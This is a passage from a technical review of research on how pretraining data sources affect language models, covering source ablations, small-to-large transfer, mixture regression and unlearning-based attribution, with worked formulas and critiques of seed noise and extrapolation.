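
Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, so seed noise could account for many of the smaller numbers in the table, and perhaps some of the larger ones. For example, removing Wikipedia, 2% of the data, raised results on contrast sets by 7.2. Contrast sets are existing test questions with small changes that make them harder. All three sets here came from datasets in the Wikipedia family, and the same removal lowered results on that family by 1.3. It is hard to see why a model would get worse at the original questions and so much better at the altered ones.

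A less obvious problem is that every row subtracts the same full-data run. If that run was lucky on some family of tests, all nine removals will look harmful there. The web and common-sense results did fall in all nine rows, even when the missing domain was 1.2% of the data, while the single book test rose in eight. The simple formula for same-budget removal, in which a token from source $k$ has a fixed worth $v_k$, offers a check. With $p_k$ for the source's share and $f$ for the full-data score, it implies

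$$\sum_k (1-p_k)\,\Delta_k = \sum_k p_k\,(f - v_k) = 0,$$

since harm from losing above-average sources has to balance the benefit of losing below-average ones. For the averages in the table, the sum is −8.7. The weights $1-p_k$ add up to 8, so a full-data run that happened to score 1.1 too high would be enough to explain the discrepancy. A real benefit of variety would explain it too, if the first tokens from any domain are worth more than later ones. Longpre and colleagues favour variety and advise developers to include as many sources as possible, but one run per condition can't distinguish it from luck.

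### Filtered web text on its own

Penedo and colleagues (2023) challenged that advice in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*. They built a dataset for Falcon, a family of openly released language models, entirely from Common Crawl. They filtered the pages strictly, removed repeated text (deduplication), and left out the curated sources that make up most of the Pile, such as books and research papers. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 27 billion tokens, averaged 56.2% on six tasks with RefinedWeb and 53.4% with the Pile. At 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens, the scores were 59.8% and 57.9%. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, report the same results and estimate the noise as a standard deviation of 0.69 points. They treat differences above 1.38 points as very likely real, and both gaps are larger than that.

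In this report's terms, the experiment is a replacement, with web text taking the place of the whole Pile. But the two datasets also differed in how carefully their makers had cleaned them. When Penedo and colleagues ran the Pile through their own filters and deduplication, they discarded 66% of it, and the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%. That left a gap of 1.0 point, which is below the threshold. So about two-thirds of web text's advantage came from cleaning, and the rest may be noise. The experiment is good evidence that a model can do without curated sources on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that curated text is worse than equally clean web text.

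The second Falcon experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the source, because Almazrouei and colleagues cleaned the curated text in a similar way to the web text. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, replacing between 1% and 100% of it with books, conversations or technical writing. No amount of any of the three significantly improved the average score on common-sense and question-answering tasks. The score fell noticeably when books or technical writing made up more than half the data. Conversations lowered it least, possibly because they resemble the tasks.

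This seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues, who found that removing books hurt performance. Seed noise might explain the difference, and so might fine-tuning, since the Falcon team tested its models without it. But both results could also be correct, because the alternatives to books in the Pile included code, patents and uncleaned web pages, whereas the alternative in the Falcon experiment was a strong web dataset.

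Later practice has supported both studies' emphasis on web text, and Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering out low-quality pages improves a model even though it leaves less data. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* describes how open datasets grew from about 9 billion tokens of Reddit-linked pages in 2019 to scrapes of the whole internet by 2025, with trained classifiers choosing the pages. The advice to include every available source has held up less well, though it still applies for some purposes. The Falcon team doubted that web text alone would compete on programming tasks or train a model to follow long texts as well as books might. Their final models, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens, still got 16% of their data from curated sources, including code.

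### From small models to large ones

All of these ablations used models with at most a few billion parameters. A developer who applies the results to a much larger model assumes that sources matter in the same way at both sizes. Several groups have tested this assumption by training small and larger models on the same datasets.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia or arXiv, and selection algorithms picked the other four. For each test set, they measured how well the small models' losses predicted the largest model's across the ten datasets. With a proxy model of 57 million parameters, which needed 175 times less computation than the largest, $R^2$ was 0.99 on the web dataset C4 and on HellaSwag (a test of common sense), 0.97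 on two other tests and 0.89 on the Pile. On SQuAD, a reading test, it was only 0.65. At 40 million parameters, the predictions were also weak for TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. The predictions were otherwise good, and on HellaSwag they were good even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

These correlations are weaker evidence about the effect of removing a single source than they seem. A model trained only on arXiv differs enormously from one trained only on Wikipedia, and differences that large are easy to rank. Dropping one source from a mixture might change the loss by a few hundredths of a nat, and a small model could predict the large differences almost perfectly while getting most of the small ones wrong.

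Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often the dataset that does better in a small experiment also does better in a large one, which is closer to the decision a developer faces. They trained 1,050 models, using 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, 25 datasets and three seeds for each combination, and scored them by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1 billion in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, using around 2% of the computation.

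How well this worked depended a lot on the test. Small models could predict results on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less computation than the target models used. On HellaSwag, they were uninformative below a certain size, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of the full-sized model helped. Part of the problem is that accuracy records only whether the model ranked the correct answer first. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer, their predictions for two programming tests went from nearly useless to about 80% correct, though two mathematics tests remained unpredictable.

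Experiments at one model size unavoidably lead to some errors, because one dataset can be better for small models and another for large ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, though they were hard to tell from noise. They also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none made better decisions than ranking the datasets at one size with the same amount of computation.

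Even at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on most tests could vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points for some datasets. If two datasets differ by one standard deviation and a developer trains one model on each, the model trained on the better dataset scores higher about 76% of the time. If they differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, it scores higher 56% of the time. Four of the 25 datasets were versions of a collection called Dolma without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, or without Flan (a set of instructions and answers). These versions probably differ less from each other than unrelated datasets do, so the 80% figure is likely too optimistic for single-source removals. Because the models are public and include repeated runs, other researchers can check this without any new pretraining.

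### The choice of learning rate

Small experiments can also mislead because experimenters usually use the same training settings for every dataset, while a developer who trains a large model will tune the settings to the chosen data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the best dataset can change with the learning rate, the number that scales each adjustment of the parameters. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of a web dataset and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

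A single training step shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the loss on the test text, $H$ the curvature of the latter and $\eta$ the learning rate. The step changes the test loss by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}^\top g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g.$$

The first term measures how strongly the training text moves the model in the direction that lowers the test loss. The second is a penalty for overshooting, and it grows with the square of the learning rate. Suppose dataset A has $g_{\text{val}}^\top g = 1.0$ and $g^\top H g = 8$, while dataset B has 0.9 and 4. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more, by 0.0096 compared with 0.0088 for B. At 0.1, B lowers it more, by 0.07 compared with 0.06 for A.

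Wang and colleagues therefore propose training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 datasets, including six versions of the Pile that each left out one source: arXiv, GitHub, European Parliament proceedings, Stack Exchange, PubMed Central or Wikipedia. The proxies had 70 million or 125 million parameters. The target models had up to 1 billion, and the researchers tuned their settings separately for each dataset. The rank correlation between proxy and target was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones.

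This correction is useful, but only for ranking the datasets. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns very little, so the difference between two such models is a poor estimate of how much a source would matter to a properly trained one. The finding also casts some doubt on the earlier ablations. The Falcon team used identical settings for every dataset in their comparison, and Longpre and colleagues list only one set for all models of the same size. Part of any effect they measured may come from how well those settings suited the remaining data. The largest target model in any of these transfer studies had about 1 billion parameters, so it is an extrapolation to assume that results from a model of that size would agree with those from a commercial one.

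### Several experiments in one run

Pretraining a larger model for each removal would avoid the extrapolation but require a great deal of compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) propose putting many experiments into one training run so that they share the compute. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, and made ten unrelated changes that together affected 1.8% of the data. Most of the changes replaced ordinary text with text written or chosen for an experiment. They repeated this with models of other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

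Each experiment had its own narrow test. In one, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted texts about invented entities, and the finished model correctly answered 25% of factual questions about them. In another, they inserted test questions with their answers. Questions that appeared four times inflated the model's score by about one percentage point, and those that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19 points. The original OLMo-2-1B served as the control for all ten experiments. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used separate training runs, and all five gave similar results.

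The method relies on the experiments not affecting one another's outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk checked this in advance by continuing the training of an existing model, which takes far less computation than a full run. They found negligible interactions between their ten experiments. They also detected dependencies between standard benchmarks with the same check, as they expected from earlier work.

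A developer could remove several sources in a single retraining run, instead of retraining once for each, when the sources are small and teach the model different things. For example, one run without a chess website and a regional newspaper would be enough to measure what each contributed, provided that the website contains nothing about the region and the newspaper has no chess column. The developer would test the retrained model on chess and on local news, and compare both results with the original model's.

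The same approach would fail for Common Crawl. Removing it from the Pile changed the results in every family of tests, so its removal would affect the results of every other experiment in the same run. Sources that can substitute for each other cause a different error. If a run leaves out both, the developer sees only their joint loss and can't tell that keeping one would have prevented it.

A combined run also can't separate the sources' effects on a broad measure such as the loss on general text. If a developer removes ten sources at once and the loss rises by 0.02 nats, the developer can't tell how much of the rise is due to removing each one. Working that out takes further runs, each without a different combination of the sources.

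## Estimating source effects from many small training runs

One way to separate the effects of many sources is to vary all their shares at once, in training runs small enough to repeat hundreds of times. In mixture regression, an experimenter trains many proxy models (small models that stand in for a large one) on randomly drawn data mixtures, then fits a function that predicts the loss from the shares. The function can predict the loss for any mixture, including one that leaves a source out, so the same few hundred runs can yield an estimated leave-group-out effect for every source.

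### RegMix

In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 17 of the Pile's 22 sources, leaving out five for copyright reasons. They first trained 512 proxy models, each with about 1 million parameters, on about 1 billion tokens apiece. They drew each model's data mixture from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1. On average the shares matched the sources' actual sizes, but they varied enough for a source to supply almost none of the tokens or almost all of them.

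Next, Liu and colleagues recorded each proxy's loss on Pile-CC, the Pile's web pages, and fitted two regressions. One was linear, with a coefficient for each source. The other, LightGBM, adds up many small decision trees, so it can represent thresholds and interactions between sources. They then predicted the loss for a large number of simulated mixtures. Predicting a million takes under ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixtures with the lowest predicted loss and trained a large model on the result.

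Liu and colleagues tested the predictions by training 64 models with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens each, using mixtures that the regressions had not seen. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.88 for the linear regression and 0.97 for LightGBM. The mixture that LightGBM recommended gave a lower loss than any of the 64. Training all 512 proxies took about 2% of the computation used to train one of the large models. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Olmix* that Liu and colleagues had used the same mixtures to decide when to stop fitting LightGBM and to report its accuracy, which probably makes the correlations somewhat too high. This reuse would hardly explain why the recommended mixture gave a lower loss than all the others.

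That mixture was 87% Pile-CC and 6.4% Ubuntu chat logs, with less than 3% from any other source. It averaged 47.3 on 14 tests, compared with 45.1 for the Pile's original proportions and 46.8 for Pile-CC alone. In a second evaluation, with five runs per mixture, it scored 41.5 and Pile-CC alone scored 41.2. So replacing sixteen sources with more web pages lowered the score by 0.3 points, a little under two standard errors. This fits the Falcon team's finding that a model can do without curated sources on tests of this kind. But Liu and colleagues had used the regression to find the mixture that would minimise the loss on web pages, so it is unsurprising that the result was mostly web pages. The mixture contained no GitHub data, which would be a poor choice for a model meant to write programs.

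Another test of the method used 100 websites, including the *Los Angeles Times* archive and the *Wall Street Journal*'s blogs. With 1,000 proxies, the rank correlation on unseen mixtures was 0.99 for models with 60 million parameters. This is encouraging for valuing a publisher's data, although ranking whole mixtures correctly is easier than estimating one website's effect accurately.

The simplest estimate of a source's effect uses the linear regression's coefficients in place of the fixed token values in the formula for same-budget removal, $\Delta_k = p_k(\bar v_{-k}-v_k)$. The sign of a coefficient is not meaningful by itself. The shares always add up to 1, so adding the same number to every coefficient and subtracting it from the intercept leaves every prediction unchanged.

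The results for PhilPapers, a collection of philosophy papers, are a reason not to read too much into either regression. According to the linear regression, PhilPapers lowered the loss on every other domain, which surprised Liu and colleagues. Yet the mixture they got from LightGBM contained none of it. PhilPapers is one of the smallest sources in the Pile, so few proxies can have trained on much of it, and both results are probably based on little data.

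### Marginal effect and full removal

A linear function implies that the first percentage point of a source does as much as the fiftieth. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, proposed a curve instead:

$$L_i = c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij}\,p_j\Big).$$

$L_i$ is the loss on test text from domain $i$, and $c_i$ is the part of that loss that changing the mixture cannot remove. The positive number $k_i$ sets the scale, and $t_{ij}$ describes how training on domain $j$ affects domain $i$. A negative $t_{ij}$ means that training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$.

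Ye and colleagues trained models on 32 mixtures of GitHub, books and Pile-CC, fitted the curve to 24 of them and used it to predict the losses for the other eight. The average error was 0.037 on GitHub and below 0.01 on books and Pile-CC. Always guessing the midpoint of the observed losses would have given errors of 0.88 on GitHub, 0.13 on books and 0.10 on Pile-CC. When they fitted the curve to five broad domains of the Pile, most domains barely affected one another, though a few helped, as dialogue did for internet text, and a few conflicted, as code and mathematics did with prose.

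The curve gives both a marginal effect (the slope of the loss as a source's share rises slightly) and the effect of full removal. Suppose source $k$'s share changes and the other sources expand or shrink in proportion, as in same-budget removal. Let $d_i$ be $t_{ik}$ minus the weighted average of the other sources' coefficients. Then

$$\text{marginal effect} = d_i\,(L_i-c_i), \qquad \Delta_k = (L_i-c_i)\big(e^{-p_k d_i}-1\big).$$

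On a single test domain, the two always agree about whether the source helps. If $d_i$ is negative, a larger share lowers the loss and removal raises it. They can disagree when the test text contains several domains, because the total loss can then include one domain's loss that falls as the source's share grows and another's that rises.

As an example, suppose a model trains on prose and code, with a share $p$ of code, and the fitted losses are $2+0.8e^{0.5p}$ on prose and $1+e^{-8p}$ on code. If the test text is 90% prose and 10% code, the total loss is

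$$L(p) = 1.9 + 0.72\,e^{0.5p} + 0.1\,e^{-8p}.$$

| Share of code | Total loss | Marginal effect per percentage point | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.720 | −0.0044 | – |
| 5% | 2.705 | −0.0017 | +0.015 |
| 15% | 2.706 | +0.0015 | +0.014 |
| 30% | 2.746 | +0.0035 | −0.026 |

At 5%, code is worth keeping and the developer should add more. At 30%, removing all the code would improve the model, but cutting it to the best share, about 9%, would improve it more. At 15%, removing a little code would lower the loss (the marginal effect), but removing all of it would raise the loss by 0.014 (the removal effect). A developer who extrapolated linearly from the slope at 15%, as influence functions do, would instead predict that removing all the code lowers the loss by 0.022.

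*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes that such curves arise because domains share basic skills but differ in specialised ones, and compete for a model's limited capacity. The first code added to a mixture would then teach a lot that prose does not, while later code would mostly take capacity and training time away from prose. Mixtures chosen using the paper's mixing law also performed better than those chosen using four earlier laws, including RegMix and the exponential law, in all four experimental settings.

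### When zero lies outside the data

A fitted function can reliably predict the effect of removing a source only if some of the proxies trained with little or none of it, which depends on how the experimenter drew the mixtures. In a pilot study with two domains, Ye and colleagues never let GitHub's share fall below 25%, so predicting the effect of removing it would have required extrapolation. Their three-domain experiment included shares of zero.

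Chen and colleagues compared sparse and dense sets of proxy runs. They set any share below 5% to zero in the sparse sets, and included some of every source in every run of the dense sets. Sparse sets led to better mixtures of web topics, perhaps because the best mixtures left some topics out. Dense sets did better for whole sources, which developers had already picked for their quality. Chen and colleagues recommend dense sets for choosing a mixture of sources, but these sets give no direct evidence about removing a source because no run leaves one out.

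Outside the range of shares tested, the prediction depends on the type of curve fitted. Suppose a source's own test loss is 2.0 when its share is 10% and 1.8 when it is 40%. An exponential with a floor of 1.5 fits both points and predicts a loss of 2.09 at zero. A power law without a floor, $L=Ap^{-\alpha}$, also fits both, but predicts 2.38 at 1%, 2.84 at 0.1% and an infinite loss at zero. *BiMix* (2024) uses this kind of power law for each domain's share. It may work well for adjusting sources that stay in the mixture, but it can't describe what happens when one is removed. Ye and colleagues rejected power laws for this reason, since models learn enough from other domains to keep the loss finite.

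Same-budget removal can be unrealistic for large sources even when the proxies cover shares near zero. Removing Pile-CC from the RegMix mixture this way would leave a training mixture that is about 50% Ubuntu chat logs. A developer would look for a new mixture instead, so the effect that matters to them is the difference between the best mixture with the source and the best one without it. Liu and colleagues trained another 512 proxies without Pile-CC to find the mixture of the other 16 sources that gave the lowest loss on web pages. The result beat the other methods' mixtures under the same restriction. If the search works, a new mixture can only reduce the harm from losing a source, so same-budget removal gives an upper limit on that harm.

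### Olmo 3 and a changing set of sources

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used mixture regression to choose the pretraining data for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the team trained proxies with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using about five proxies for every group of data. The groups included web topics and programming languages as well as whole sources. For each test task, the team fitted a separate function to predict the model's error on the correct answers from each group's share of the training data. It then searched for the mixture with the lowest average predicted error, without repeating any group more than about four to seven times.

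| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Tokens used (billions) | Share available | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 | 805 | 10.4% | 13.6% |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 1.5% | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 | 152 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| arXiv | 21 | 51 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 | 2.5 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Code and mathematics gained the most. The final model was trained on the mathematical web pages about 4.5 times on average. The team saved question-and-answer data for later stages of training, partly because it changes test results so much that it could confound ablations of other sources.

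During development, the team kept adding, revising and dropping datasets, and each change could alter the best mixture. Chen and colleagues, who developed the mixing method, studied how much of the old mixture a developer can keep. In their solution, the developer freezes the relative shares of the unaffected sources, treats them as one block, and searches only for the right balance between that block and the new sources. For example, suppose three sources have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%. If the search gives a new source 60%, the old ones get 10%, 10% and 20%. If the developer drops a source, the rest expand in proportion, as in same-budget removal, and the developer needs no new proxies.

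Chen and colleagues tested this on a sequence of five changes that ended with 64 groups. Their models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Searching from scratch after every change took 832 proxy runs and improved average test performance by 12.2% over sampling each group in proportion to its size. Reusing the old shares took 216 runs and improved it by 11.6%. Searching from scratch with a similar number of runs improved it by 10.8%.

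Reuse worked less well when a new source overlapped in content with an old one. When Chen and colleagues added a large code dataset to the web data, the best share for web pages about software development changed markedly, while the other topics' shares stayed about the same. Recalculating that share along with the code's closed most of the gap. This took 272 runs in total and gave a gain of 12.0%. They knew which topic to recalculate because the overlap was obvious, but they have no general way to find overlaps automatically, so a developer with less familiar data could miss one.

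They found other weaknesses in mixture regression:

- Proxies with 1 million parameters ranked mixtures much less reliably than larger ones, with a correlation of 0.73 with the 1-billion-parameter models, against about 0.9 for proxies of 15 million or more. This seems to contradict RegMix, but the models in RegMix's public code turned out to be closer to 15 million parameters.
- The mixture with the best predicted result was not the best in practice. A penalty for straying from the sources' natural proportions gave better models, even though it made the predictions worse. An optimiser tends to pick out mixtures for which the regression is too optimistic.
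- The best mixture depended on how often they allowed data to repeat. As they relaxed the limit, the share of software pages rose and the share of literature fell. Literature had partly been filling space that the regression would rather have given to software, so its share was a poor measure of its worth.

Chen and colleagues ran these tests on models with 1 billion parameters and say that testing larger models would increase confidence in the results. Other researchers have built model size into the mixing law, so the recommended mixture can change as models grow. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports higher test accuracy than earlier methods with less computation, on models with up to 55 billion parameters (1.2 billion of them active for each token).

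### Should better training decisions be the test?

In the position paper *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should judge data attribution by the pretraining decisions it improves. A ranking of documents by influence is useful only for the run it describes. But if researchers can identify the property that made the influential documents useful, they can look for it in new data. Matlin and colleagues want to select data from a fresh corpus using such properties and compare the results with those of methods that need less compute, including filters and mixture regression. Every method would get the same total budget, which would have to cover finding the property. They say their position fails if selection using properties found by attribution doesn't beat the filters.

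Work on data mixtures shows why the computation used by the small runs has to be counted. Ye and colleagues used their method to choose a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and the result was as good as training on the default mixture for 48% more steps. To find that mixture, they trained proxies of four sizes, from 70 million to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures, using 30 billion tokens for each run. Since computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, the proxies took about 5.7 times as much as the final run. At that scale, training for longer on the default mixture would have been more efficient. The search would save computation overall only if the final run were at least about 12 times larger and the gain stayed the same.

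Chen and colleagues' method does much better. Their 272 small runs took about a quarter of the computation of one final run, and their best mixture matched the result of proportional sampling in a third of the steps. The search and the shorter run together would take less than 60% of the computation of one full-length final run. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, a search of that size would take less than 0.1% of the total computation. Proportional sampling is a weak baseline, though. RegMix also easily beat the Pile's original proportions, but it barely beat using only web pages, which requires no search.

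Matlin and colleagues argue that this means attribution has to beat a method that already works and takes little compute. Attribution's record so far is mixed. Heo and colleagues found that choosing fine-tuning data by plain influence scores gave worse results than choosing at random, but that accounting for interactions between examples gave better results than random. The main example in Matlin and colleagues' position paper is a study that used influence scores to find toxic tokens and reduced a model's toxicity at least fourfold by suppressing them in training. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the resulting criterion on a new corpus, or compared it with low-compute classifiers after counting the compute used to discover it.

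Their proposed experiment may also be too small to settle the question. It requires at least three training runs per method, and by the rule for seed noise, three runs are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more. A criterion with a real but modest benefit could easily fail, and under the protocol, failure on two different abilities would count as a refutation at that scale.

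The equal-cost test suits developers, who use attribution to decide what to train on next. It is less suited to a publisher who wants to know what its articles contributed to an existing model. Matlin and colleagues themselves distinguish past contribution from future value, and warn that an estimate of the effect of reweighting data doesn't justify a claim about removing it. A method can also choose good mixtures while misestimating the effects of individual sources. RegMix's mixture and Pile-CC alone performed almost equally well, so a regression could have been badly wrong about most of the other sixteen sources and still recommended a good mixture.

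## Removing a source after training: unlearning and separable modules

Ablations need a new model for every source, and mixture regression needs hundreds of small ones. Training one model and then removing a source from it would take far less computation. Researchers have tried this in two ways. Some use unlearning, which changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the source. Others design the model so that each source trains its own set of parameters, which a developer can delete later.

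### Running training backwards

Isonuma and Titov call their unlearning method UnTrac. UnTrac starts from the trained parameters $\theta_0$ and shifts them in the direction that raises the loss $L$ on batches $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ from one dataset (gradient ascent):

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \eta\,\nabla L(z_i,\theta_{i-1}),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $T$ steps, the dataset's estimated effect on a test text $Z'$ is the rise in test loss,

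$$L(Z',\theta_T) - L(Z',\theta_0).$$

If making a model worse at predicting news articles also makes it worse at predicting toxic statements, the articles presumably helped it predict those statements.

UnTrac needs one unlearning run per training dataset, while a second version, UnTrac-Inv, needs only one per test. UnTrac-Inv raises the loss on the test text and records how much the loss on each training dataset rises. The two methods agree for a single small step, because a step on training batch $z$ changes the loss on test batch $z'$ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)^\top\nabla L(z')$, and a step on $z'$ changes the loss on $z$ by the same amount. Their results diverge as the steps accumulate, so UnTrac-Inv should work best with a few steps on large batches.

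Influence functions are a special case of unlearning that takes a single step over the whole dataset and multiplies the gradient $g$ by the inverse Hessian instead of a learning rate. The parameters then move by $H^{-1}g$, and to first order the change in test loss equals the group influence. UnTrac takes thousands of steps and recalculates the gradient after each one, so it can pick up effects that a single step misses.

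Isonuma and Titov compared these estimates with same-budget removals, using their 125-million-parameter model and its eight pretraining datasets. They measured the loss on toxic statements, on sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns, and on false answers to questions. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual effects, first with eight equal-sized datasets and then with datasets of different sizes. TracIn is an older method that adds up products of gradients from copies of the model saved during training.

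| Method | Toxic, equal | Biased, equal | False, equal | Toxic, unequal | Biased, unequal | False, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Influence functions (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Only the two unlearning methods had positive correlations throughout. The correlations are mostly modest, though, and with only eight datasets, a single correlation would have to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant. Isonuma and Titov therefore split each test into 4 to 13 subsets and averaged the correlations, which reduces the noise from the test text but not the uncertainty from having so few datasets. They also chose their settings by looking at the results for toxic statements, which probably inflates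 the correlations in the toxic columns a little.

The results of both methods depend heavily on the settings. With plain gradient ascent, as in the formula above, UnTrac's correlation on toxic statements was −0.15. It reached 0.42 with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. Low learning rates made UnTrac unstable. UnTrac-Inv failed with a batch size of 1, and with a batch size of 256 it improved for several passes over the test text and then got worse. To check the settings on a new model, a developer would have to retrain it without some of the datasets, which is what unlearning is meant to avoid.

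Each UnTrac run used 10,000 sequences, 1/32 of the number in a full training run, and took about four hours on one graphics processor (GPU). UnTrac-Inv took about half an hour per test, plus the time to measure the losses.

### Forgetting too much

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the earlier averaging example, retraining without 25 numbers whose mean is 80 moves the model's only parameter from 50 to 40. Gradient ascent on those 25 numbers pushes the parameter away from 80. If each step increases the distance by 1%, the parameter passes 40 after 29 steps, reaches about 20 after 70 and is below zero after 100. Without retraining, a developer can't tell that the process should have stopped at the 29th step. UnTrac's scores can therefore rank datasets that have gone through the same unlearning procedure, but the size of a score doesn't estimate how much removing the dataset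 would change the model.

Substitutes cause a different error. In the earlier example of two news agencies that report the same events, training without agency A did not reduce performance. Gradient ascent on A's articles makes the model worse at those facts even if it also learned them from B, with no further training on B to restore them. The estimate for A could then approach 10 points, the drop from removing both agencies.

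Isonuma and Titov also tested whether answer format distorts the results. They were concerned that unlearning an unrelated task with the same answer format as the test would damage the model's ability to answer in that format, making the dataset look influential. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on four small datasets, two with a task similar to the test and two with an unrelated task. In each pair, only one dataset used the test's answer format (digits, for example). In both sets of tasks they tried, UnTrac ranked both similar tasks above both unrelated ones, so they concluded that the format had no undue effect.

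The results still suggest that a shared answer format distorted UnTrac's scores somewhat. When models were retrained without each dataset, the two unrelated datasets proved about equally unimportant. UnTrac scored the one with the matching format higher, by 0.6 standard deviations in the first set and 0.8 in the second. It also underrated the similar task in the other format in both sets. The tasks differed so clearly that these errors didn't change the main conclusion, but such errors could matter more for pretraining sources, which have far more in common than an answer format.

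### Unlearning towards the rest of the data

A better procedure would teach the model what it would have learned without the source. Murata, Takida and colleagues attempt this in *GUDA* (2026) for diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. In training, a diffusion model receives pictures with noise added and learns to predict the noise.

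Here the measured quantity concerns a single generated picture $x$, and the groups are classes of object or artistic styles. Murata and colleagues use the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a number that is never higher than the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the picture and is much easier to compute. The score of group $k$ is

$$\text{ELBO}(x;\theta_{\text{full}}) - \text{ELBO}(x;\theta_{-k}),$$

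where $\theta_{-k}$ are the parameters after unlearning the group. A positive score means that the group helped the model to produce the picture.

The unlearning minimises a sum of two losses. For the first, the software adds noise to a picture from the unwanted group. It then calculates what noise would have produced the same noisy picture from each of the ten closest remaining pictures, and trains the model to predict a weighted average of the results. A model unlearning cars might learn to turn a noisy car into a truck, which is plausibly what a model that had never seen a car would do. The exact form of this loss has the same optimum as retraining on the remaining data, but the practical form drops a weighting factor and uses only the ten neighbours.

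The second loss keeps the model's predictions on the remaining pictures close to the original model's. This protects the model's other abilities but also adds a bias, because a retrained model would make somewhat different predictions on those pictures too. In the averaging example, the first loss would pull the parameter towards 40 and the second towards 50, so weighting them equally would give 45.

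Murata and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They trained a model on all ten classes. Then, for each class, they retrained a model without that class and separately unlearned the class from the original model. For 2,048 generated pictures, they checked whether unlearning and retraining identified the same class as most influential.

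| Method | Same top class as retraining | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 72.7% | 2 hours |
| Single-example scores, averaged by class (DAS) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Visual similarity to each class | 66.2% | under a minute |
| Guessing | 10% | – |
| Retraining | – | 208 hours |

GUDA's lead over DAS is about 22 pictures and could easily be chance, so its advantage over DAS is speed. Its lead over visual similarity is larger, but still only 6.5 points. Agreement fell to 61.9% with a different forgetting loss, taken from earlier work on erasing concepts, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the unlearning method.

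Agreement was weak below the top class, and the average rank correlation over all ten classes was 0.27. Seed noise may partly explain this, since most classes probably have little effect on any one picture and the comparison used a single retrained model per class. The ELBO is another source of uncertainty. When Murata and colleagues scored the same retrained models with a slower, more direct estimate of the probability, the top class was the same as under the ELBO for only 68% of the pictures. GUDA therefore agreed with retraining on the top class about as often as the two scoring methods agreed with each other.

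A second test used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model. To make the model unlearn a style, the researchers trained it to respond to prompts for that style as the original model would respond to prompts for the same subject in another style. GUDA identified the most influential of 16 styles for 45.6% of pictures, compared with 33.8% for visual similarity and about 6% for guessing. GUDA took 9 hours, compared with 46 for retraining.

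"Retraining" here meant fine-tuning the public version of Stable Diffusion again without one style's 400 pictures. One of the styles was Cubism, and Stable Diffusion's pretraining data almost certainly included cubist paintings. The experiment is therefore a fair test of removing a style from the fine-tuning data, but measuring what an artist's paintings contributed to Stable Diffusion itself would require removing them from the pretraining data.

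### Averaging models trained on parts of a corpus

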